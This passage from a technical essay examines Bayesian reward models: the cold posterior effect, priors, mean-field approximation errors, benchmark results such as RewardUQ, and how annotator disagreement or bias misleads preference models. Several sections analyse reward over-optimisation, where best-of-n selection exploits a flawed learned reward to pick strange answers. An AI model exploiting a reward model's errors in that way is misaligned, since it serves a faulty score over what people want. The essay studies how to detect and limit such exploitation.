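T is the *temperature*. At T = 1, the formula gives the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate the distribution around its peaks, and as T approaches 0, only the MAP estimate remains. Neural networks often predict best at a T far below 1, a pattern called the *cold posterior effect*.

### What cooling does to a posterior

The log density of a Gaussian with mean m and variance v is −(w − m)²/(2v) plus a constant. Dividing this by T is equivalent to multiplying v by T, so cooling reduces the variance and does not change the mean. In an earlier example, one rating of 1 turned an N(0, 1) prior into an N(0.5, 0.5) posterior. At T = 0.1 this becomes N(0.5, 0.05). Applying Bayes' rule to ten copies of the rating, with a tenth of the original prior variance, would give the same result.

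Some researchers apply the temperature only to the likelihood, which they call *tempering*. The rating then counts ten times while the prior stays the same, and the result is N(0.91, 0.09).

The choice between tempering only the likelihood and cooling the whole posterior matters for reward models. In the length-and-accuracy example, the comparisons left a standard deviation of 0.3 for w₁ + w₂ and 2 for the untested difference w₁ − w₂. Tempering the likelihood at T = 0.01 reduces the first to 0.03 and leaves the second at 2. Cooling the whole posterior to the same temperature reduces them to 0.03 and 0.2. The cold model then assigns 95% probability to between 40% and 60% of people preferring a padded answer, although the data contain no comparisons involving one.

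If the prior and the likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, the posterior at temperature T = 1 gives the best predictions on average, and cooling can only make them worse. Better predictions from counting each observation ten times, a form of cooling, are therefore evidence of a mistake in the prior, the likelihood or the calculation. When the mistake is in the prior or the likelihood, using more computation to get closer to the exact posterior may not improve predictions.

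Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew attention to the problem in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled the posterior of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. At temperature T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of one ordinarily trained network. The predictions improved markedly below T = 0.1 and stayed good down to T = 0.0001, where the average beat the single network. A classifier of film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. At least two teams had lowered the temperature by accident, one through a programming mistake.

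*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) defends changing the posterior's temperature, arguing that someone who believes the model is wrong should adjust the temperature to reflect that belief. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a designer which part of the model is wrong.

### The case against the prior

Wenzel and colleagues mainly suspected the prior. They drew each weight from a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and found that a typical draw put most of the training photographs into the same few classes. (A reward model has a similar fault if its prior makes almost every comparison near-certain.) Changing the variance did not remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures.

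If the Gaussian prior is at fault, a better prior should make cooling unnecessary. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* tested this, starting with the weights of networks trained without any prior. Fully connected networks had more very large weights than a Gaussian predicts, while neighbouring weights in image filters tended to be similar. The paper then built priors with these properties and sampled the posteriors at several temperatures.

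| Network | New prior | Cold posterior effect | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Heavy-tailed | Gone or reversed | Better |
| Small convolutional | Heavy-tailed | Gone | Mostly worse |
| Small convolutional | Correlated Gaussian | About the same | Slightly better |
| Residual | Correlated Gaussian | Larger | Better, especially when cold |

The results for the fully connected networks support the suspicion about the prior. The other rows show that the size of the cold posterior effect is a poor measure of a prior's quality. In the small convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors removed the effect by making cold posteriors worse, and in the residual network the better prior made it larger.

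Varying the size of the dataset is a cleaner test, because the prior enters the posterior only once, however many observations there are, so a bad prior should do the most harm when data are few. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, sampled posteriors for photographs of house numbers. With the full training set, T = 1 was close to the best temperature. On random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 photographs, temperatures below 1 worked better, and the difference was larger for smaller subsets. On an artificial problem where a straight line separates two classes best, the posterior at T = 1 gave a more complicated boundary than the cold one, which suggests that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions.

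This explanation is also possible in theory. Fortuin notes that even in linear models, which need no approximation, a wrong prior can make a temperature below 1 the best choice.

### Labels that should count more than once

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to a misspecified likelihood. People who assemble image datasets often discard ambiguous pictures. If they keep a picture only when S labellers independently agree on its label, the probability that all of them say "cat" is the single-labeller probability raised to the power S, so the likelihood should count that label S times. For example, if one setting of the weights gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single label favours the first setting by a factor of 1.5, but three agreeing labels favour it by a factor of 3.4. Ordinary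 training software counts the label only once, and tempering with T = 1/S roughly corrects this.

Aitchison tested this on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. He trained one network on the galaxies the volunteers agreed on most and another on galaxies chosen at random. Cooling changed the test error and the log likelihood by a factor of about three for the first network, but by only about 20% for the second. In another experiment, most of the effect disappeared when he trained on about 50 separate labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph instead of one. He concedes that 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, much as tempering does, but argues that Bayes' rule requires using all the labels that people gave.

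The theory does not easily explain some other results. Noci and colleagues found no effect when they trained on the full CIFAR-10 and house-number datasets without augmentation, although both datasets had been curated. When they simulated curation themselves, the effect appeared only if they also curated the test set.

*Data augmentation* can also cause observations to be miscounted. Engineers commonly train on mirrored and shifted copies of each photograph, but the usual calculation neither treats these as separate observations nor builds the symmetry into the prior. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the photograph experiment of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Sommer and Rügamer rely on this result when they attribute much of the effect to augmentation and to the choice of likelihood for classification, and defend the exact posterior as a target. They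 are probably right about large image datasets. But augmentation can't be the only cause, because the effect also appeared with the film-review classifier and the small subsets of house numbers, neither of which used augmentation.

### Errors of the approximation

Wenzel and colleagues tried to rule out errors in their sampler. They drew artificial data from the prior of a small network, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average for the exact posterior. Their small-batch sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both did best at T = 1. Noci and colleagues note that other researchers had found the cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression when the model assumed too much noise. The posterior there has an exact formula, so the effect can occur without a bad approximation.

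The approximation alone can make a model's uncertainty wrong, even when the prior and likelihood are correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear models. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, and is known for overconfidence because it understates the spread of the weights. The paper shows that mean-field predictions are on average too uncertain for inputs like the training data, and too certain in other directions.

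In the length-and-accuracy example, the Hessian has diagonal entries of 11.44 and off-diagonal entries of 10.94. The mean-field Gaussian cannot represent the correlation between the two weights, so it gives each one a variance of 1/11.44, or 0.087. Both w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ then have a variance of 0.175.

| Distribution | Spread of w₁ + w₂ (tested) | Spread of w₁ − w₂ (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with correlations | 0.30 | 2.00 |
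| Mean-field, T = 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Mean-field, T = 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean-field, T = 23 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Tuning the temperature on ordinary held-out comparisons gives a value of about 0.51, which matches the correct spread for those comparisons but makes the spread for padded answers nearly seven times too small. Correcting the spread for padded answers would take a temperature of 23, which would ruin the predictions for ordinary comparisons.

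The problem grows with the number of weights, because the mean-field approximation spreads the information the data provide about one direction across all of them. In an artificial problem with 1,024 weights and inputs that all rose and fell together, mean-field predictions barely differed from the prior, even for inputs like those in the training data. On real regression tasks with 500 features, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 best matched the exact predictions on familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs needed higher temperatures, often above 1. Their evidence from actual neural networks is still slight, though a network 512 units wide did have much wider error bars around its training data than one 16 units wide.

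### Four prior families and seven methods

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested combinations of prior, approximation and temperature. They used convolutional networks for MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing, both sets of small greyscale images, and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. The priors were Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t distributions, which differ mainly in how heavy their tails are. Temperatures ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They trained without data augmentation so that it would not confound the results. For each combination, they chose the learning rate and batch size by validation accuracy, then ran three random seeds.

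Two of the seven methods were mean-field variational inference with different optimisers. A third was a linearised Laplace approximation, run only with the priors its software supported. The other four train a group of networks, called particles, that move towards probable weights. Two of these methods also push the networks' weights apart, and the other two push their outputs apart.

| Method | Response to cooling | Overall performance |
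|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | Strong improvement | Weakest, even at its best temperatures |
| Laplace approximation | Depends on the dataset and measure | Good log likelihood, poor calibration |
| Particles with different weights | Slight | Often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Particles with different outputs | Somewhat clearer | Often as good as ordinary training or better |

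The prior family hardly mattered. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the available priors nearly coincided at every temperature. The curves for the other measures mostly did too, though they separated somewhat in a few cases, such as one particle method on the clothing images. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then consider the prior family. They favour particle methods at a low temperature.

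This advice is useful for image classifiers, but it does not rule out the prior as a limit on reward models. The study varied the priors' shapes but not their scales, and in a reward model the scale determines how decisive people are expected to be. Its training sets had tens of thousands of images, and the results of Noci and colleagues suggest that a prior's faults show up mostly with smaller training sets. None of the priors contained knowledge about the task, and Cheng and colleagues themselves say that structured or learned priors could behave differently.

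The comparison between methods is also narrower than it looks. The study's Laplace approximation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so in the length-and-accuracy example it gives the same 0.42 in both directions as the mean-field Gaussian. Three of the seven methods thus ignore correlations between weights, and these three have the clearest problems. The study includes no Markov chain Monte Carlo, so it can't show whether an accurate sample of the posterior would need cooling. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, heavy tails made a difference in the sampling experiments but not in the supplementary runs with a mean-field method, so a crude approximation may hide the differences between priors.

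### From photographs to comparisons

No published study seems to have varied the temperature of a posterior over a reward model's weights. Hong and colleagues came closest by varying λ/N, the coefficient on the term for their uniform Beta prior, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. Their loss is the standard variational loss when this coefficient is 1 and a tempered version otherwise. They tried λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with up to 16 examples, so the coefficient was almost always below 1 and fell as low as 0.006. They found larger errors without the prior's term, which is some evidence against lowering the temperature without limit, but those errors concern uncertainty about single pairs, not about weights.

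Other papers use "temperature" differently. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) divides the reward gap by a temperature τ inside the Bradley–Terry formula. Lowering τ makes each setting of the weights predict more consistent choices, while lowering T narrows the range of settings without changing what each one predicts. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) raises likelihood ratios to the power 1/T to help a search move between candidate reward functions, and returns only the best one it finds.

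Some evidence comes from outside image classification. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) sampled the weights of networks that estimate the long-run reward of each move in simple video games, with no curated labels or augmentation. Scores still rose as T fell from 1 to 0, even in the game for which they had tuned the settings at T = 1. Lowering T also helped in a task designed to reward exploration, where one would expect too little uncertainty to hurt. They suspect that both the Gaussian prior and the assumption of Gaussian errors contribute to this effect, and a heavier-tailed prior improved the scores. However, these networks learn partly from their own earlier estimates, which makes the likelihood harder to specify than it is for human comparisons.

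For comparisons, the curation argument mostly weighs against using a cold posterior. A single annotator usually judges each pair, and under the Bradley–Terry model a person picks the worse of two answers 27% of the time when the utility gap is 1. Aitchison found that adding random errors to CIFAR-10 labels first removed the cold posterior effect and then reversed it. He took this as evidence against a bad prior as the cause. That seems too strong, since a cold posterior that fits wrong labels too closely would do badly under most explanations of the effect. For reward models, the finding matters more than its explanation because their labels are usually noisy.

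It may even be right to give each answer less than full weight. If one annotator with an unusual dislike of lists judges 500 pairs, those judgments are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about what people want. A temperature above 1, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1, would roughly correct for this. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022), a theoretical work that covers learning from preferences, uses a power of at most ½, so each observation gets at most half its usual weight.

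Filtering could reintroduce curation. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree. With a utility gap of 1, the better answer wins 73% of individual judgements but 95% of the pairs that survive. Individual judgements would reach 95% only with a gap of 3, so a model trained on the surviving pairs will learn gaps three times too large to describe any one person's judgements.

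The other two explanations apply more directly to reward learning. Many reward-learning problems have few comparisons, sometimes only 60 answers from one person, and Noci and colleagues found the largest effect when data was scarce. Reward models with independent Gaussians over their weights would also have the error that Odgers and colleagues describe, because their features tend to be correlated, as length and accuracy were. The prior is therefore the more likely limit for a robot that learns from a few dozen answers. For a mean-field language reward model with 60,000 comparisons, the approximation is the more likely limit on familiar pairs, but the prior still determines what the model should predict for unfamiliar ones.

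Tuning the temperature for accuracy is risky whether the prior or the approximation limits the model. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, lowering the temperature made the smaller networks worse at detecting that images were unfamiliar, including some networks whose accuracy it had improved, although it helped the residual network. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that lowering the temperature may help when the test data differ from the training data. In a reward model, it could therefore improve the average prediction on unfamiliar answers while making the model worse at detecting that they are unfamiliar.

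### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would need a reward model small enough for long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, such as a network of a few thousand weights on top of a frozen language model. The experimenter would train three versions of this model, each on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 comparisons and at temperatures from 0.01 to 30.

| True utility function | Source of the answers | Meaning of a best temperature below 1 |
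|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the prior | Bradley–Terry model | The sampler is inaccurate |
| Same network, fitted to human judgements | Bradley–Terry model | The prior is wrong |
| Unknown | Several people per pair | The prior or the likelihood is wrong |

In the second version the likelihood is correct by construction, so if cooling helps an accurate sampler, the benefit should shrink as comparisons accumulate and vanish under a better prior. In the third, the experimenter could train once on every answer and once on only the unanimous pairs. If curation matters, the best temperature should be lower for the unanimous pairs. The experimenter could also run mean-field inference, a Laplace approximation and an ensemble on the same data. The difference between each method's best temperature and the sampler's would measure the effect of the approximation.

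The scoring should cover two sets of held-out pairs. One should resemble the training data, and the other should separate qualities that always appeared together in the training pairs, for example by comparing long inaccurate answers with short accurate ones. Image benchmarks rarely include anything like the second set. Without it, the experimenter could choose a temperature that looks ideal on the first set but leaves a spread of 0.3 where the right value is 2.

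## Whether the uncertainty rises where the learned reward is wrong

An uncertainty estimate protects against a faulty reward model only if it is larger where the model's errors are larger. If the estimate is the same for every answer, subtracting it from the rewards leaves their order unchanged, so an optimiser picks the same answers. If it is smaller for the answers that the model overrates, subtracting it makes the optimiser favour those answers even more.

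Supporters of Bayesian reward models expect the estimated uncertainty to rise where the learned reward is wrong, because optimisation leads to answers unlike the training data, and the plausible settings of the weights should disagree about those answers. Critics reply that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this disagreement. They add that some errors come from a wrong assumption about how people answer, and all the plausible settings share those errors.

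### How selection finds errors

The simplest way to optimise a learned reward is *best-of-n selection*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model. The language model itself does not change, so n alone sets the strength of the optimisation. To compare this with reinforcement learning, researchers convert n into a KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers depart from what the language model would normally write:

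KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. (Yang and colleagues note that the formula later turned out to be only an upper bound.)

An example shows why a larger n can do harm. Suppose 99% of the answers are ordinary. Their true utilities follow a standard Gaussian, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other 1% are strange, such as one phrase repeated for a page, and each has a true utility of −2. The reward model has learned nothing about them, so their scores are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. An ideal uncertainty estimate would be 0 for the ordinary answers and 3 for the strange ones. In the last column, the program subtracts twice that estimate from each reward before selecting an answer.

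| n | Chance of selecting a strange answer | Average true utility | Average true utility with the ideal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 75% | −0.7 | 3.2 |
| 12,500 | Almost 100% | −2.0 | 3.5 |

In small batches, selection mostly finds better ordinary answers. In a large batch, though, some strange answer nearly always gets an unusually high score, above every ordinary one, and the true utility falls sharply. With the ideal uncertainty estimate, the true utility keeps rising. An estimate of 1 for every answer would not change the third column.

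### An early test on a language reward model

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with the Laplace approximation over adapter weights. Their models were small by the standards of 2026. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from those labels. The language model then wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts.

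One batch of answers per prompt was enough to estimate the result for every n. Among N answers sorted by reward, the i-th from the bottom is the best of n randomly chosen ones with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the top three have probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 in ascending order. Weighting the large model's scores by these probabilities gives the expected true reward for the chosen answer.

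By its own scores, the small reward model kept finding better answers as n grew. By the large model's scores, the answers improved and then got worse. Penalising uncertain rewards considerably reduced this over-optimisation. The penalty also took more off the rewards as n grew, so selection was indeed reaching answers with higher uncertainty. An ensemble of ordinary reward models did much better than a single one too, and adding the Laplace approximation to each of its members brought a further gain. (The conclusion of the paper says that the method also gave the best results in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n selection.)

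The uncertainty estimate contained some useful information, since a uniform penalty could not have changed which answers won, but the experiment does not show that this information came from the posterior. The linearised Laplace approximation computes an answer's standard deviation from the gradient of its reward with respect to the adapter weights, and answers with extreme features may well have both extreme rewards and large gradients. A penalty on the size of the gradient or the length of the answer might have worked just as well, but the study tested neither.

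The test also excluded errors from human mistakes or disagreements in the labels, because the same large model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The small model's errors came from its size, its training and its limited data, the conditions most favourable to an uncertainty estimate based on the weights.

### How exact inference can be confident far from the data

Any remaining failures may persist even with a more accurate approximation than Laplace. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, examine infinitely wide networks that learn from ratings, for which inference is exact, and find that the uncertainty often doesn't reflect where the training data lie.

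They start with a thought experiment about a model that allows only two functions, which disagree everywhere. Applied to rewards, the two could be "longer is better" and "shorter is better". A few dozen comparisons between short answers would settle which one is right, and the posterior would then show just as little uncertainty about answers a hundred pages long. This follows correctly from Bayes' rule, but the certainty about long answers comes from the assumption that no third function is possible.

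Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but the prior still decides how much a rating of one outcome reveals about another. Suppose people have rated a single outcome x₁ a total of m times, with noise of variance s². For a Gaussian process with kernel k, the variance of the utility at a new outcome x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²/m)

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the part that the ratings remove. With a distance-based kernel such as the radial basis function (RBF), exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the first term is 1 everywhere and the second approaches 0 as x moves away from x₁. D'Angelo and Henning point out that with this kernel the posterior variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density.

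The kernel of a wide ReLU network, which depends on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them, has neither property. The table compares the two kernels after 100 ratings that average 1, with noise of variance 0.1. The outcome x₁ is a vector of length 1. The ReLU network has one hidden layer, no biases and a prior variance of 1 at x₁. Each entry gives the predicted utility and its standard deviation.

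| New outcome | RBF kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ itself | 1.00 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.03 |
| The origin, where all features are 0 | 0.61 ± 0.80 | 0 ± 0 |
| x₁ doubled | 0.61 ± 0.80 | 2.00 ± 0.06 |
| x₁ multiplied by 10 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 9.99 ± 0.32 |
| A vector of length 1 at right angles to x₁ | 0.37 ± 0.93 | 0.32 ± 0.95 |

The two kernels agree about the last outcome, which differs in kind from x₁, and disagree about outcomes that differ in degree. Without biases, every function that a ReLU network can compute doubles when its input doubles, so ratings at one point fix the utility along a whole line. If x₁ describes a fairly long and detailed answer that people liked, the network predicts that ten times as much length and detail is ten times as good, and it attaches a small standard deviation to that prediction. An optimiser that subtracts two standard deviations would still see a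 reward of more than 9. (Biases loosen the link, so a network with biases needs ratings at several points along the line before it becomes so sure.)

D'Angelo and Henning found the same kind of mismatch in their experiments. With two clusters of data points in a plane, the uncertainty of an RBF kernel traced the clusters, but the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network did not. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of moderate width gave similar patterns to the infinite ones, so the result is not specific to infinite width. The activation function mattered a lot, and networks built from cosines behaved almost like the RBF kernel. The prior over the weights also mattered, since two priors that fitted the same data well could give very different uncertainty outside it.

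They also trained the infinite ReLU network on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits. The most uncertain test image of those digits had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain photograph of clothing, although uncertainty should have been higher for clothing, which was not in the training data. Because the comparison used these extremes, it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

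Their argument implies that building knowledge into the prior can make a model confident where it has no data, even as it improves predictions. In one example with a periodic true function, a periodic kernel halved the test error compared with the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029) and had higher model evidence. But it was also confident far from the data, because a periodic function has the same shape everywhere. Knowledge about preferences would have the same effect. An engineer who assumes that more crash safety is always better gets good predictions from a few answers, but also gets confidence about designs that nobody has compared, which is a benefit if the assumption is right.

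Rügamer's 2026 analysis of ReLU networks with one hidden layer gives an extreme case. If the network is exactly the size of the true function, and that function meets certain conditions, the function's values in a limited region of inputs determine all the weights, except for reorderings and rescalings of the units that don't change the output. Enough data from that region therefore determine the predictions everywhere else. Those predictions would be correct if people's utility were a small ReLU network, but there is little reason to think it is.

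The spread of the weights isn't a reliable warning sign either, because it can stay wide after the predictions have settled. Rügamer found that this leftover spread can cause errors in methods that use the weights directly. In continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks, the spread distorted estimates of which weights were important and made the updates too restrictive. Correcting for it helped the network adapt.

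Some failures to flag unfamiliar inputs come from measuring the wrong quantity. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, note that researchers often use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with noise. They measure the disagreement between posterior samples instead, but the mismatch between uncertainty and data remains. They also ask researchers to describe the safety-relevant abilities of Bayesian networks carefully to practitioners.

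These results refute the claim that an exact posterior is automatically more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show that reward models lack this property. The experiments use ratings instead of comparisons, and most have only one or two input dimensions. Even the link between the RBF kernel and the density of the data is likely to fail when the inputs have many dimensions. A reward model also computes its utilities from the features of a pretrained language model. Depending on those features, a page of repeated phrases may lie in a new direction or further along a familiar one. Both kernels would give high uncertainty in the first case, but the ReLU kernel would not in the second. This may be why Yang and colleagues got a useful signal from a network that doesn't guarantee one.

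### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, provides the most systematic evidence on language reward models. It compares four methods using the same procedure.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on shared, frozen features | The heads |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head | Adapters throughout the network |
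| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer | The language model itself |
| Bayesian last layer | A Gaussian over one linear layer on frozen features | That layer |

The dropout method uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward output. The reward of an answer is then a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, plus a constant that depends only on the question.

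The researchers applied each method to Qwen 3 general language models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and to Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested the adapter ensemble and the dropout method only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computation. They trained every combination of method and model on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), a Skywork set (about 77,000) and the Tulu 3 set (about 273,000). They tested all the trained models on RewardBench, whose pairs cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

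Each reward model outputs an interval for every answer's reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model predicts 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident on 600 of those and on 60 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.71 − 0.17, or about 0.55. A model with the same accuracy that is always confident scores only 0.40. But an always-confident model that is right on 900 pairs scores 0.62, so higher accuracy can outweigh having no useful uncertainty. The weight of 0.2 is a deliberate compromise. With a weight of 0, the score would compare only the share of right predictions that are confident with the share of wrong predictions that are confident, which is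 closer to testing whether uncertainty rises with error.

The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The two methods with frozen features did worse than the others when they started from a general model instead of one already tuned for rewards. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to greater overconfidence.

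*RewardUQ* also measures calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the difference between that probability and how often people actually made the choice. It was typically below 0.10 for every method. A second error measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted intervals. It was typically below 0.04, although it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads with the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest models gave many probabilities close to one half, and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from it.

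A model can be well calibrated without being more uncertain where its learned reward is wrong, because calibration is a property of averages. If a model assigns a 70% probability to the option it ranks higher in every pair, and that option is preferred 70% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't show which predictions are wrong. Very wide intervals also pass the second test, because an interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible frequency.

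A model can also get a respectable ranking score when its uncertainty is completely uninformative. Suppose every answer's interval extends 0.5 either side of its reward. A prediction then counts as confident whenever the two rewards differ by more than 1. Wrong predictions tend to involve smaller differences than right ones, so fewer of them will count as confident, and the rewards alone will produce the score. A fair test would compare each method with a version that has constant intervals. The comparison between methods was also uneven, because the intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the reward for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but only half of one for the Bayesian layer.

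The main limitation, which *RewardUQ* acknowledges, is that it did not train any language model against the rewards, in order to study the uncertainty in isolation. RewardBench consists of answers collected in advance. None of them was selected as the best of 12,500 candidates or produced by thousands of training steps against the same reward model. In the example with strange answers, a test on a few hundred typical answers would contain only a handful of strange ones, and a reward model could do very well on it even if it could not estimate their value.

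### Annotators with opposite tastes

The errors discussed so far come from gaps in the data. More comparisons of the right kind would fill these gaps, and a good posterior would at least represent them. But the posterior over the weights cannot represent an error in the likelihood, which is the assumed link between utility and choice. D'Angelo and Henning say in a footnote that treating the weights as uncertain does not account for uncertainty about whether the model itself is correct, and they assume in their analysis that it is.

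Suppose 60% of annotators like detailed answers and 40% like brief ones. The utility gap within each group is 4, so people choose the kind they prefer 98% of the time. A detailed answer then wins 0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 59.6% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model with one shared utility function fits this with a gap of log(0.596/0.404) = 0.39 in favour of detail.

| Comparisons | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | True gap in each group |
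|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.20 | +4 or −4 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.02 | +4 or −4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.002 | +4 or −4 |

(The middle columns assume that the sample matches the expected share exactly and that the prior has little influence.) More data reduce the model's uncertainty around a mild preference for detail, which no annotator has. After 10,000 comparisons, both groups' real gaps are more than 170 standard deviations from the estimate. A better sampler would reproduce this result more accurately, and all members of an ensemble would produce it too. A calibration test would not detect the error, because 59.6% is the correct prediction for a randomly chosen annotator.

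The error can also reverse a decision. Suppose the minority's gap is 10 instead of 4, perhaps because the detailed answers contain something harmful to them. They now choose the brief answer almost every time, but they already did so 98% of the time, so the overall share of choices for detail falls only from 59.6% to 58.9%. Each choice counts equally, however much is at stake for the person making it, so the model still scores detailed answers higher. But if the two groups' utilities share a scale, the average utility gap is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, and brief answers are better on average.

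The failure of every method on Zhou and Biyik's crowd labels suggests that this problem is not confined to invented examples.

### What choices alone cannot reveal

Some mistakes about how people choose leave no trace in the data, unlike the mistake of ignoring groups with different tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of both what someone wants and how that person turns those wants into actions, and prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. For example, a chess player who loses might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

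The Bradley–Terry formula gives a simple example of their result. With a constant β for how reliably people follow their utilities, the probability of choosing A over B is σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). Changing the signs of both β and u leaves every probability unchanged. Any set of comparisons therefore fits two descriptions equally well: people usually choose what they prefer, or they have the opposite preferences and usually choose what they dislike. If the prior allowed negative values of β as readily as positive ones, even a million comparisons could not show which description is right. Designers of reward models avoid this problem by assuming that β is positive. This assumption about people is very reasonable, but no comparison supports it.

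Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest explanation of people's behaviour need not be the true one. Some degenerate explanations are about as simple as possible, such as that a person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. The true explanation has to describe both human values and human biases, which takes more information. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning preferences requires some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation.

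In chatbot training, the practical concern is that annotators' choices partly misrepresent their preferences, not that they reverse them. Suppose annotators can't check facts and lean towards answers that sound confident. If u is utility and h is this pull, they choose between A and B according to (u + h)(A) − (u + h)(B), so comparisons reveal only the sum u + h. The ordinary model sets h to zero everywhere and attributes the whole effect to utility. It therefore learns that people value a confident tone, and its uncertainty about this shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

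### Modelling the people as well as the preferences

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can fairly reply that these faults come from one particular likelihood, not from Bayes' rule. If annotators differ or have biases, a designer can include that in the model so that the posterior accounts for it.

A natural choice for the two groups is a mixture, in which a share π of annotators has one utility function and the rest have another. Whether researchers can fit it depends on how they collect the data. If every annotator answers once, a 59.6% share for the detailed answer is equally compatible with two opposed groups and with a single group that has a weak preference. If annotators judge several similar pairs, a person's answers to two such pairs would agree 96% of the time under two opposed groups and 52% of the time under one group with a weak preference. A hundred annotators answering twice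 would be enough to distinguish the two explanations, provided the dataset records who gave each answer.

A less demanding alternative gives each answer's reward its own noise. *RewardUQ* describes models of this kind, in which the network outputs a mean and a variance for every reward. The difference between two rewards then varies from one judgement to the next, which flattens the logistic curve and moves the predicted probability towards one half where the variance is large. Such a model can learn that detail is contentious, and an optimiser could then avoid contentious answers, but the model can't identify which people like what. The four methods that *RewardUQ* compares all make the simpler assumption that the reward has no noise and all the randomness is in the choice.

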